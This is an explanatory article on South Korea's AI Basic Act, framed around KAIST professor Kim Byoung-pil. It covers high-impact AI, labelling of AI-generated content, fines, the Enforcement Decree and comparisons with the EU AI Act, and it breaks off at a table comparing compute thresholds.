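# Kim Byoung-pil on South Korea's AI Basic Act

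## Who Kim Byoung-pil is and what the AI Basic Act does

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in full the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust, is a general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting the AI industry and places safety and transparency duties on companies that build or offer certain kinds of AI. Kim Byoung-pil (김병필, also written Byoungpil Kim) is a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) who works on AI, data protection and fairness, and has helped Korean public bodies write guidance on AI.

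### Kim's work

Kim works in KAIST's School of Business and Technology Management and belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy. According to the OECD's profile *Byoungpil Kim*, he was instrumental in drafting the Korean Financial Services Commission's Guideline on AI Fairness for Financial Institutions and the Korean Copyright Commission's Guidebook on Copyright of Generative AI. So he has helped government bodies write the kind of practical guidance that much of the AI Basic Act now depends on.

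No statement by Kim on the Act itself has been found, whether on Korea's need for such a law, the balance between promotion and regulation, or the rules the government has since written under it. He may still have made one.

The closest source is a column about privacy, *Artificial intelligence everywhere*, which Kim wrote for the Korea JoongAng Daily in September 2023. It starts with the "intelligent" appliances in his own home, which had changed his life very little. The capable systems ran in large companies' data centres, and a household could use them only by sending its data over the internet. He thought many people would refuse if that meant letting a machine watch who visits and what they do at home. "Privacy protection should not be selective but essential," he wrote. He proposed keeping the data in the house or the company, on models small and cheap enough to run there, and he expected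 developers to start competing on cost and power use as well as on size.

In that column, Kim treats protection as a condition for people adopting AI at all. The same idea underlies the Act, which has both "development" and "trust" in its title. But the column came out fifteen months before the Act passed, and in it Kim proposes an engineering fix and doesn't call for legislation, so it is weak evidence of what he would want from a law.

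His most recent known contribution is a chapter in a Korean textbook on AI law and policy, published in September 2026 with 34 authors. *인공지능의 법과 정책...각계 전문가 34명 저술* (Bang, 2026) reproduces the editor's introduction and the table of contents. Kim wrote the chapter on the uses of AI and the AI industry, in the part of the book that teaches law students the technical background. Lee Sang-yong of Konkuk University wrote the chapter on how law regulates AI.

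The book's editor, Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University, is also helping to lead an effort to amend the Act. The Korean AI Law Society, of which he was president, set up a committee of 65 experts to study amendments on 25 February 2025, about two months after the vote. Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* describes five subcommittees, whose work includes the Act's scope, duties and sanctions, and special provisions for innovation. The article names only Choi among the members, and it is unknown whether Kim is one of them.

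### From nineteen bills to one law

The Act began as 19 separate bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing by a Korean law firm, attributes five to members of the then-governing party, twelve to the opposition and two to sponsors from both sides. The firm counted Korea as the second jurisdiction with a general AI law, after the European Union. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls the Act the world's first comprehensive national framework, which is consistent with the firm's count because the EU is not a nation.

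Much of the Act concerns state support for the AI industry. When the bill passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT, 2024) listed support for research and development, training data and AI data centres, along with a national AI commission and a safety research institute. MSIT must also draw up a plan every three years to promote AI and strengthen the country's competitiveness. Most of the duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36.

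The Assembly amended the law before it took effect. Shin & Kim dates the amendment to 30 December 2025, while *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the international law firm DLA Piper, dates it to 31 December. The amendment renamed the commission the National AI Strategy Committee and widened its membership and mandate. It also defined training data and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. Some of these changes applied from 22 January 2026, while others needed detailed rules first and were due to follow on 21 July.

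Critics disagree about whether the Act favors regulation or industry. Asia Economy reported in March 2025 that people in industry and academia saw it as a regulatory law presented as a promotional one, with terms so vague that any company developing AI might fall under it. Financial News made a similar complaint in a December 2025 editorial, and urged Korea to consider why the EU, which had legislated first, was delaying full implementation of its own law. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act and social security, concluded nearly the opposite, that Korea had combined a European model based on basic rights with an American one based on industry, and had put more weight on industry. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Yang was describing the balance of the whole statute, whereas the companies were worried about a handful of articles and could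 not tell whether those articles applied to them.

### Who has duties, and for which AI

The duties fall on AI business operators. An operator is either an AI developer, which builds and supplies AI, or an AI deployer, which offers products or services that use it. As Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) sets out, these companies come under the Act's transparency and safety rules when they provide AI of three kinds:

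- high-impact AI, which operates in fields the Act lists and may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights;
- generative AI, which brings duties to inform people and label what the system produces;
- models with very large training compute, meaning the total number of calculations used to train them.

A single product can belong to more than one group. The heaviest duties apply to operators of high-impact AI, who must, among other things, keep the system under human oversight.

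The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) describes four levels in the EU AI Act: prohibited systems, high-risk systems, systems with lighter transparency duties, and all other systems, which the EU law leaves unregulated. Korea's classification is simpler and has no list of banned practices. Its "high-impact" category is also defined differently from the EU's "high-risk" category.

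The Act also recognises two groups that are not operators. Users receive an AI product or service and have no duties. Affected persons are those whose life, safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects, whether or not they use it. If software looks for cancer in medical scans, for example, the company that builds it is a developer, and a firm that sells a diagnostic service based on it is a deployer. The hospital that runs the tool on its patients is a user, and the patient is an affected person. Under a principle in Article 3, affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as that is technically and reasonably possible.

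Chang Yeo-kyung is executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean civil society group. In a January 2026 interview with Kim Seong-i, *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, she said the Act's biggest flaw is that it exempts the organisations that apply AI to people, such as hospitals and employers. She wants affected persons to have rights of their own, including the right to know if their data has trained a model, to opt out, and to receive an explanation. To support the right to an explanation, she wants companies to have a duty to keep records and a regulator to have the power to investigate. She also wants the National Human Rights Commission to help assess the effects of AI, because she does not trust a ministry with an industrial outlook to do it alone.

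Her objection is hard to dismiss in the hospital case. The developer may know how accurate its software was in testing, but the hospital decides which patients to scan and how far a doctor may rely on the output. A law that binds only suppliers affects those decisions indirectly, through the instructions and safeguards that come with the product. Other Korean laws, such as those on medicine or personal data, may still bind the hospital.

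### Fines and the grace period

The Act's penalties are small. Article 43 caps the administrative fine at 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. A company can be fined for three things: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea if it is a foreign company that the Act requires to have one, and disobeying an MSIT order to stop or correct a violation.

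For most duties, MSIT can fine a company only if the company ignores an order to correct a violation. If a deployer neglects human oversight of a high-impact system, for example, MSIT must first establish the violation and order a correction.

MSIT has put even these fines on hold, announcing a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026. During this period it would advise companies, and would open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of rights. The duties have applied since the grace period began, so an operator that ignores them is breaking the law, but it faces no fine until late January 2027 at the earliest.

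European fines are much higher. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent. The top fixed amount is well over a thousand times the Korean maximum, and the turnover percentage widens the gap for large firms. However, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the fines attached to them do not apply yet. Korea's duties are already in force, but for now there are no fines for breaching them.

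### The Enforcement Decree

The Act leaves the specifics to subordinate rules. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which writes detailed technical requirements into the law itself. The main subordinate rule is the Enforcement Decree, a government regulation that sets thresholds, procedures and exemptions. MSIT drafts it and publishes the draft for comment, and the cabinet approves it without a vote in the National Assembly. MSIT also issues guidelines, which explain how it interprets the Act and the Decree but do not have the force of law.

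A change that MSIT proposed in May 2026 shows how much can depend on this. The amended Act tells the government to consider the views of people who have difficulty using AI products and services when it makes policy. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the draft Decree extended this group to job seekers, women whose careers had been interrupted, farmers and fishers, and employees of smaller companies outside the capital region. Few readers would have guessed from the statute alone that those employees might be included, but the ministry reasoned that people in all these groups have less access to expensive, high-performance AI.

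A senior official told Asia Economy in early 2025 that MSIT had chosen to enact the law first, because the technology was growing so quickly, and to supplement it later "with amendments or enforcement decrees". The first full draft of the Decree followed on 8 September 2025. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, wrote in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that many observers abroad had expected something close to the EU's risk-based approach, but that the draft was different.

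Sangchul Park, an associate professor of law at Seoul National University, has made the more far-reaching criticism. He argues that the government's ambition to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, together with its preference for light regulation, created pressure to cut compliance costs and overlapping rules. The regulator used administrative rulemaking instead of asking the Assembly to amend the statute. Park argues that this changed the law's underlying logic, which had centred on safety and the protection of affected persons.

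The charge concerns both who decides and what they decided. Legislators can delegate detail to a ministry, as the Act plainly does, so a narrow threshold or a generous exemption in the Decree is not by itself an abuse. Park's point is persuasive only if the Decree and guidelines, taken together, leave affected persons with less than the Assembly meant to give them. The official's remark helps him a little, because the official treated amendment and decree as interchangeable ways of completing the law. The December 2025 amendment also helps him a little, because the Assembly reopened the statute but mainly changed provisions on institutions and support for AI, leaving the disputed duties on companies as they were. But the Act's wording was loose enough in places that anyone writing the decree would have had to make real choices.

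Legislators have since proposed changes to the Act itself. An (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, with differing aims. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would require operators to set limits in advance on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may do. A third would add to the Act the principle that developers may train AI on non-personal data. Seven of the nine had gone to committee by early August.

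The government wants other ministries to build on the Act. Ha Jung-woo, standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said on 6 November 2026 that the committee would set a common direction for ministries to follow when writing or revising their own AI-related laws. Cho (2026) quotes him in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* as saying that companies should be able to predict the rules and the public should be able to feel safe.

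## Which AI systems count as high-impact

An AI system counts as high-impact only if it operates in one of the fields listed in Article 2 of the Act and is likely to significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights, or to put them at risk. A harmful system in an unlisted field is therefore not high-impact under the Act.

The list names ten fields, which Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, groups by whether AI mainly affects people's rights or their physical safety. The rights group covers hiring and loan review, public services, school assessment, the provision of healthcare, and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. The safety group covers energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport. An eleventh item, at the end of the list, lets the government add further fields by decree (*Framework Act on the Development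 of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

Earlier drafts used the term "high-risk AI". The Assembly changed it to "high-impact AI" while merging the nineteen bills, and Park traces the new term to a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. In Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee Hae-min, the legislator who proposed the term, said that the law regulates impact instead of risk in order to protect the people affected by AI as well as its users.

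There is no analysis of the definition from Kim to draw on. The most detailed one available is Park's, but he is not a neutral observer. He works with the National AI Strategy Committee and chaired the group of scholars whose draft became the model for the committee's plan to amend the Act.

### How MSIT judges a significant effect

The Act doesn't define "significant". MSIT published a guideline on its meaning on 22 January 2026, and in most fields the answer depends on how far the system works without a person. The guideline covers electricity supply, water supply and hiring if they are fully automated, health services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene, and cars at level 4 or above, which can drive themselves without a human ready to take over. A few fields have other criteria. Medical devices count only if they belong to the highest risk class, and in schools the guideline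 covers level tests, student records and exams. For loans, it covers certain types of review that AI "significantly" affects.

According to Park, this leaves out most uses in which a person takes part in the decision. MSIT said that few systems apart from level 4 cars currently qualify, and that the rules are meant for future risks. But the Decree also exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the operator's duties if they comply with the transport laws, and does the same for digital medical products, nuclear power facilities and self-navigating ships under their own laws. This is reasonable, since a carmaker should not have to prove the same thing to two regulators. Still, it means that operators of level 4 cars, MSIT's main current example of high-impact AI, may have few of these duties.

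The degree of automation is also an imperfect measure of a system's effect on people. Suppose a program ranks 2,000 job applicants and a recruiter interviews the top fifty. The company can argue that its hiring is not fully automated because the recruiter chooses whom to hire, but the program has in practice rejected the other 1,950 applicants.

Under Article 33, an operator must check whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. If it is unsure, it may ask MSIT to confirm. MSIT must answer, and can set up a committee of specialists to advise it. Article 33 sets no deadline for the answer and leaves the procedure to the Decree. It also doesn't require a company to tell anyone when it decides its own product is not high-impact, so a mistake may come to light only after something has gone wrong.

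### What operators of high-impact AI must do

Article 34 requires an operator to have:

- a risk management plan, which it must also carry out;
- a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically feasible;
- a plan for protecting users;
- people who manage and supervise the system;
- documents showing what it has done to make the system safe and trustworthy.

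These duties are binding, and MSIT can order a company to correct a failure. MSIT publishes specific measures for each duty, but Article 34 only allows it to recommend them. Operators can also comply by taking equivalent measures that the Decree recognises.

Under MSIT's guideline on these duties, the developer makes the system explainable and prepares the overview of its training data, while the deployer writes and implements the explanation policy. Both have to manage risks, test and monitor the system, collect feedback, arrange human supervision and keep records.

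Article 35 encourages operators to carry out an impact assessment but does not require it. An operator must "endeavor" to assess in advance how its product will affect people's basic rights, and any assessment must consider groups that are vulnerable to AI. A company that skips the assessment faces no order or fine, but it has a commercial incentive to do one because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

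Park objects that these duties are the same for very different systems. Someone refused a job needs to know the criteria behind the refusal, whereas for a railway control system the useful information is safety standards, test methods and incident logs. He thinks supervision should differ too. For decisions about people's rights, he would require the organisation making the decision to have a person take part in each one. For systems such as power grids, he would require the developer to have a person monitor the system and step in during an emergency.

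His more serious objection is that Article 34 calls for a plan to protect users, and MSIT reads "users" as the hospital or employer, not the patient or job applicant. MSIT tries to make up for this in its guideline by telling operators to also consider the people directly affected when they are not the users. It recommends collecting those people's views every three or six months. Park finds no basis for this in the Act, and companies can ignore the recommendation.

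MSIT may have weakened what the Assembly intended, since Lee's account suggests that at least one of the law's sponsors meant it to protect affected persons. But Article 34 itself contains the word "users", so part of the problem began in the Assembly. MSIT made it worse by treating the organisations that run AI systems as users in need of protection.

### An example: screening loan applications

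Suppose a software company builds a program that scores loan applications. A second company resells it, a bank buys it, and a customer applies to the bank for a loan. Park works through a similar case involving a hiring tool, and his reasoning gives these roles:

| Party | Under MSIT's reading of the Act | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | AI developer, and also a deployer because it supplies the product | Provider |
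| Reseller | AI deployer | Distributor |
| Bank | User | Deployer |
| Loan applicant | Affected person | Affected person |

The program meets the first condition, because Article 2 names loan review. If it approves and rejects applications by itself, it very probably meets the second. The software company and the reseller then have the duties in Article 34, but the bank, which decides how much weight to give the score and which customers to lend to, does not.

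If a bank employee makes the final decision, all four parties keep their roles, but the program may no longer be high-impact. A hiring tool used this way would probably not be high-impact, because the guideline covers only fully automated hiring. The wording for loans is looser. An employee who reads the whole file and treats the score as one fact among several can reasonably be said to be making the decision. But if the program recommends 300 rejections and employees overturn only three, AI has clearly had a significant effect on the result. The bank could tell from its records which of these is happening, but the companies that have to classify the program may never see them.

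Human supervision raises a similar difficulty. The software company can train the bank's staff and add a way to override the score, but it cannot make employees review applications properly.

A bank that builds the program itself may have no duties under these articles, even if the program makes every decision. MSIT's guideline doesn't treat a company as a deployer if it uses AI internally for its own business, or if it only supplies results that AI has helped to produce. An app in which customers deal directly with the AI is harder to classify, because the bank could then be providing them with an AI service.

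Relying on this reading is risky for banks, because the guideline does not bind the courts and Park thinks MSIT has misread the Act. The Act defines a deployer as someone who provides products or services "by use of" a developer's AI, and he argues that this fits a business that runs an AI system much better than one that resells it. If a court agreed, the bank would have the duties after all. Some applicants also have protection under the Personal Information Protection Act, which Yang notes gives people rights to consent and to information where AI processes their data.

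### High-risk AI in the EU

The EU AI Act has two lists of high-risk systems. One covers AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices, lifts and machinery. The other, in Annex III, covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Much of this overlaps with Korea's list, but Annex III is more specific. Its employment section, for example, covers promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring, none of which Korea's list mentions.

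The EU law also exempts systems in these eight areas that pose no significant risk, for instance because they carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. A program that scores individual borrowers profiles them, so it stays high-risk even if a bank employee makes the final decision. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

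The EU also places duties on the bank. As the deployer, it must assess the effect on basic rights before using the system, supervise the system, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make decisions about them. Resellers have much lighter duties, such as checking that the product carries the required safety mark. Korea instead encourages the reseller to carry out the impact assessment, although the reseller never meets the applicants and would have to imagine how a bank might use the program.

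The EU bans some AI practices, including manipulating people in harmful ways, collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It also bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Kim Ki-tae and Shin Young-kyu (2025), in *Implications of the EU AI Act for South Korea's Social Security System*, identify this ban as the most relevant to welfare. Korea's Act does not ban social scoring. A welfare office's scoring system could at most be high-impact, and under MSIT's guideline probably only if it were fully automated.

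Lee defended the absence of bans by saying that "you cannot regulate imagination". That is a fair reason not to ban AI that nobody has built, but it doesn't apply to everything the EU bans, because companies already sell software that they say can read employees' emotions.

The EU's bans have applied since February 2025. Its postponed high-risk duties will start on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Korea's duties, which are weaker, therefore came into force nearly two years before the EU's. Park asks why Korea hurried, since MSIT already plans to revise its impact assessment guideline once the EU publishes its own template.

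### Too broad or too narrow?

Much of the criticism from industry is about uncertainty. In Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Choi Kyung-jin called the definition of high-impact AI the leading example of unclear regulation in the Act. CCIA (2025), a US trade association for technology companies, told MSIT that the draft Decree did not properly separate the duties of developers and deployers. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who finally receives a product, not a company that builds AI into its own service.

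Companies that make general-purpose models also worry that they may have duties for systems they don't know about. A bank's supplier could build its loan program on a language model without the model's developer knowing, and Park finds that MSIT's guidelines don't settle whether the developer then has duties. If anyone can download the model, the developer may have no way to contact its users. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked MSIT to apply the high-impact duties to finished systems rather than the models inside them.

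The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects to the whole approach. The Korean edition of its report argues that the Act misdiagnoses the risks of AI, and that high-impact status gives companies more administrative work without making them more accountable. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes replacing "box-ticking paperwork" with performance standards and tests of whether systems meet them.

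ITIF's criticism of the paperwork has merit, because three of the five duties in Article 34 are to have a plan. A lender's software supplier could have excellent plans and still sell a program that wrongly rejects many reliable borrowers. A performance standard might limit how often that happens, or how much the error rate may differ between men and women. But someone would have to choose those limits separately for loans, hospitals and railways, which would take much longer than asking every company for a risk plan. ITIF also wants high-impact status, rather than revenue and user numbers, to decide which foreign companies face stricter oversight, which would make the category's unclear boundary matter even more.

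The complaint that the category is too broad is weaker now that MSIT has interpreted it so narrowly. The complaint still has some force, because the Act's wording remains broad and MSIT can rewrite its guideline without an Assembly vote.

Civil society groups think the category is too narrow. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that the draft Decree added no new fields and recognised a significant effect in only a few specific cases. Its main example is the robotic patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel began using at its Dangjin plant in August 2025, which critics said were a way to monitor workers. The robots were unlikely to count as high-impact, so their supplier might not even need a risk management plan. A coalition including the lawyers' group Minbyun and the Institute for Digital Rights has also campaigned for EU-style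 bans.

Judging by MSIT's own guideline, the civil society groups have the better case about scope, because a category that contains little besides self-driving cars does not do much for people denied a job or a benefit by an AI system today. Despite their dispute over scope, CCIA and the civil society groups both reject the idea that a business running AI on other people is a "user" in need of protection. The National AI Strategy Committee has accepted part of the criticism. Its action plan, finalised in February 2026, describes the Act's regulatory provisions and the draft rules under them as lacking clarity, fairness and enforceability, and calls for amendments.

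Several of the bills introduced in summer 2026 would change which systems the Act covers. An reports that Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten others want high-impact AI to include systems that significantly affect decisions about workers' roles, tasks and management. This would bring Korea closer to the EU's list, but it might not cover the patrol dogs unless the company used their recordings to make decisions about its staff. Another bill, from Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party, would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before using AI and to control its access to their systems. These duties would fall directly on organisations that use AI, but they concern security, not fairness to the people affected.

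The bill that Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and his co-sponsors introduced on 3 August addresses a different danger, from models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. It would let the state designate such models as "high-risk" and manage them. Unlike in the EU law, "high-risk" here refers to what a powerful model could do, for example in a cyberattack, rather than the field in which someone uses it. The sponsors argue that the Act's general provisions on high-impact AI are not enough to deal with such models. As of 7 August 2026, neither this bill nor Jeon's had got beyond the committee stage.

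## Labels for AI-generated content and safety duties for large models

Articles 31 and 32 of the Act apply well beyond high-impact AI. Article 31 requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI or looking at something it made, and already affects chatbots, games and video tools. Article 32 requires the companies behind very large models to assess and manage the risks, though it may not yet affect anyone.

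Kim's known writing covers neither labelling nor the use of training compute to regulate models, so the arguments about both come from other people.

### What companies must disclose

In August 2024, before the Act passed, MSIT announced that the law would require watermarks on AI-generated content in response to deepfakes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. Article 31 goes further. In a March 2026 newsletter, Shin & Kim separates it into three duties, all of which can apply to the same service.

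An operator must tell users in advance that its product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI. It can do this in the terms of service, on the screen or, for an offline service, on a sign that people will see before they start.

Under the output label rule, the operator must mark text, pictures, sound or video produced by generative AI as AI-generated. The Decree allows a label that people notice or one that only software can read. Software-readable labels include information stored in the file (metadata) and patterns hidden in the image or sound (digital watermarks). An operator that uses a software-readable label must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output.

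The deepfake disclosure rule applies to sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality. Users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made the content, and the operator must consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of its main users. MSIT's guideline does not accept a hidden mark for deepfakes. Because the rule depends on realism, a convincing video of an empty street could need a disclosure even though it shows no people.

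The guideline is more relaxed about output that stays inside the service. A chatbot can give a notice at the start or keep a logo in the chat window, and a game can show in a character's name that the character is AI. A program that helps write documents needs a logo and a notice before use, but not a label on every paragraph. Once the user can download or share the output, the label has to be on the output itself:

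| Exported output | Ordinary AI-generated content | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Note in the document header, or metadata | Not applicable |
| Image | Visible logo, or a watermark or metadata | Visible logo |
| Video | Logo or opening notice, or a watermark or metadata | Logo for the whole video |
| Audio | Notice at the start, or a watermark or metadata | Notice at the start |

The rule for audio looks weak because anyone can cut the first few seconds from a recording of a cloned voice, and the rest carries no audible warning.

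For artistic and creative works, the Act lets the operator disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, the notice could appear before a film instead of during it.

### A video generator and a film-maker

A company runs a website that turns written descriptions into video. A film-maker uses the site to make an eight-second clip of a crowd running from a burning city hall, and the result looks real.

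Suppose a woman uses a company's site to generate a realistic eight-second video clip. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the company must tell her in advance that the site uses generative AI. A notice on the screen is enough while she watches the clip on the site, but if she downloads it, the file needs a logo that stays visible for all eight seconds. If she had asked for a cartoon dragon, the company could have put the label in the metadata and told her so when she downloaded the file.

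The company therefore has to decide which clips look real, and do so automatically if it has many customers. The artistic exception is even harder to apply. The company can't tell whether the burning city hall is for a feature film or a false news report, so a cautious company would put a logo on both.

The film-maker then crops out the logo and uses the clip in her film. She has not broken Article 31, because she is a user, not an operator. Shin & Kim reaches the same conclusion about a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, and about a film company that uses AI to make an actor look younger. In the film company's case, the developer of the age-changing technology and the firm that sells it as a service to film companies have duties, but the film company and the streaming platform do not.

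The answer can change if the business does more with the AI. An entertainment company that creates a virtual singer for fans to talk to is offering a conversational AI service, so it has to tell them they are talking to AI. Shin & Kim advises looking at each business's role separately.

### What the labels miss

The rule that lets a feature film show an unlabelled AI-generated fire, which poses little risk to viewers, also covers a person who removes the logo and posts the clip as news. MSIT cannot punish that person under the Act for removing the label, and Article 31 does not require the platform to preserve it or warn viewers. Digital Today reports that instructions for removing labels are spreading on YouTube and social media, and that some need only the tools built into Windows or Mac computers.

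Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University's Graduate School of Technology Management, told Digital Today that the law should recognise "distributors" as a separate group so that it could cover platforms. He also wants legislators to consider sanctions for users who delete or damage deepfake labels. China makes platforms responsible for managing labels, while California requires free tools that let people check whether AI made something.

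Deepfake sex crimes are part of the case for stricter rules. Korean police recorded 1,827 of them between November 2024 and October 2025 and arrested 1,438 people. Detected cases had risen by 50.1 per cent in a year. But labels do little against this harm, because a fake sexual image can humiliate the person in it even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, and an offender can look for a tool that adds no label. Labels are more useful against deception, such as a false news clip, but only if they are still there when people see the content.

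Companies also have practical complaints, which Jeong Ju-yeon, a specialist at the Korean start-up support organisation Startup Alliance, describes in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026). She finds that industry broadly accepts the purpose of labelling, but wants to know what counts as AI-generated, whether labels can survive distribution and who is responsible for them. Much commercial use of AI consists of editing or converting something a person made. She warns that if the same duty applies to all of it, companies will have more work while users gain little protection.

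### Four bills on labelling

Legislators have responded to both sets of complaints, and their bills don't fit together well.

Kim Dae-sik of the People Power Party wants stricter labels. His amendment to the Act would require operators to mark the output itself with a code, text or symbols that users can clearly identify. It would also make it a crime to damage, forge or alter the label, with a fine of up to 20 million won. Jung (2026), in *Korean bill seeks strict watermark mandate on AI-generated content*, reported on 17 May that Kim Dae-sik had introduced the amendment the week before.

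A bill by Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party would instead amend the law on information and communications networks. It would also ban people from tampering with labels when they distribute AI-generated content, but it would further require platforms above a certain size to support watermarks and take technical measures to stop people from damaging or forging them. The maximum administrative fine would be 10 million won.

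Kim Woo-young, also of the Democratic Party, introduced a bill on 8 July to exempt AI from the labelling duty if it only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the data or meaning that the user supplied. The Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation* gives background generation, colour correction and tidying up the screen as examples of work that has caused concern. Kim argues that a uniform duty covering simple corrections does not fit how creators and companies work.

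His case is persuasive for colour correction but less so for background generation, because putting a politician in front of a different crowd can change what a picture means. The exemption would be safer if it covered AI editing only if the editing was both standard and left the meaning unchanged.

On 26 July, Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed dividing the labelling work between developers and deployers. An reports that under his bill developers would add machine-readable labels, and deployers would add labels that users can recognise. This partly answers CCIA, which had asked MSIT to distinguish the two groups' duties. The division also makes technical sense, because a developer can build a watermark into its model but may have no control over what another company's customers see.

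The two People Power Party bills would be hard to combine as they stand. Ahn's would let developers rely on a hidden mark, whereas Kim Dae-sik seems to want a recognisable one in every output. Cho's bill could work with either. Without something like it, even a better label added at creation has little chance of surviving a determined editor. Any penalty for removing labels should, however, distinguish deception from ordinary cropping.

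None of these proposals is known to have become law. When An wrote about them on 7 August 2026, Kim Woo-young's and Ahn's bills were either with the Assembly's science and technology committee or still open for public comment. An Assembly official expected the committee to hear from industry and users.

### Labels under EU law

In the EU, the film-maker must disclose a deepfake. Article 50 of the EU AI Act puts this duty on anyone who uses the video generator professionally, and separately requires the company that provides the generator to mark its output in a machine-readable form. If the film is obviously fictional, she can make the disclosure without disturbing the audience, perhaps in the credits. A person who makes a deepfake for purely private, non-professional purposes does not have to disclose it under this article.

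The EU also defines a deepfake more narrowly, as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic. A realistic image of a street that doesn't exist might need a visible disclosure in Korea but not in the EU.

The EU also requires publishers to disclose when AI has generated or altered an article on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Korea requires the supplier of the writing tool to label the text, but a newspaper that uses the tool is in the same position as the film-maker.

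Two of the Korean bills resemble parts of Article 50. Kim Woo-young's exemption is very close to the EU's existing exemption for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the input. Ahn's bill, like the EU law, separates hidden marks from visible disclosure. But a Korean "deployer" is a company offering an AI service, so his bill would still not cover the film-maker who publishes a deepfake, whom the EU would call a deployer.

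The EU AI Act doesn't make platforms preserve labels either. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce certain risks to society, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so.

### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 concerns AI systems that took an exceptional amount of computing to train. The Decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. To be covered, a system must also meet criteria set by MSIT, which take account of how advanced the technology is and how serious the risks are.

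An operator whose system meets the whole test must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a risk management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send MSIT the results of this work. For example, a developer might test before release whether its model helps people break into computer networks. After release, it would watch for that kind of misuse and have staff ready to restrict access. Article 32 does not require the developer to get MSIT's permission before releasing the model.

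When the Act took effect in January 2026, MSIT said that no model in Korea or abroad met the test. Computing power alone probably doesn't explain this, because the research group Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times the threshold. MSIT either did not accept such estimates or thought that models above the threshold did not meet the other criteria.

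No model is publicly known to meet the full Korean test, but the answer from January may be out of date because developers have since released much more capable models. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so MSIT would need information from them to know which models had passed the threshold.

### A model between the two thresholds

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have capabilities great enough to create "systemic risk". This is the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health, safety or basic rights, that could spread through the many products built on the model.

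A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls between the two. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 500 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens would therefore need:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

This is half the Korean threshold and five times the EU's.

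| | South Korea | EU |
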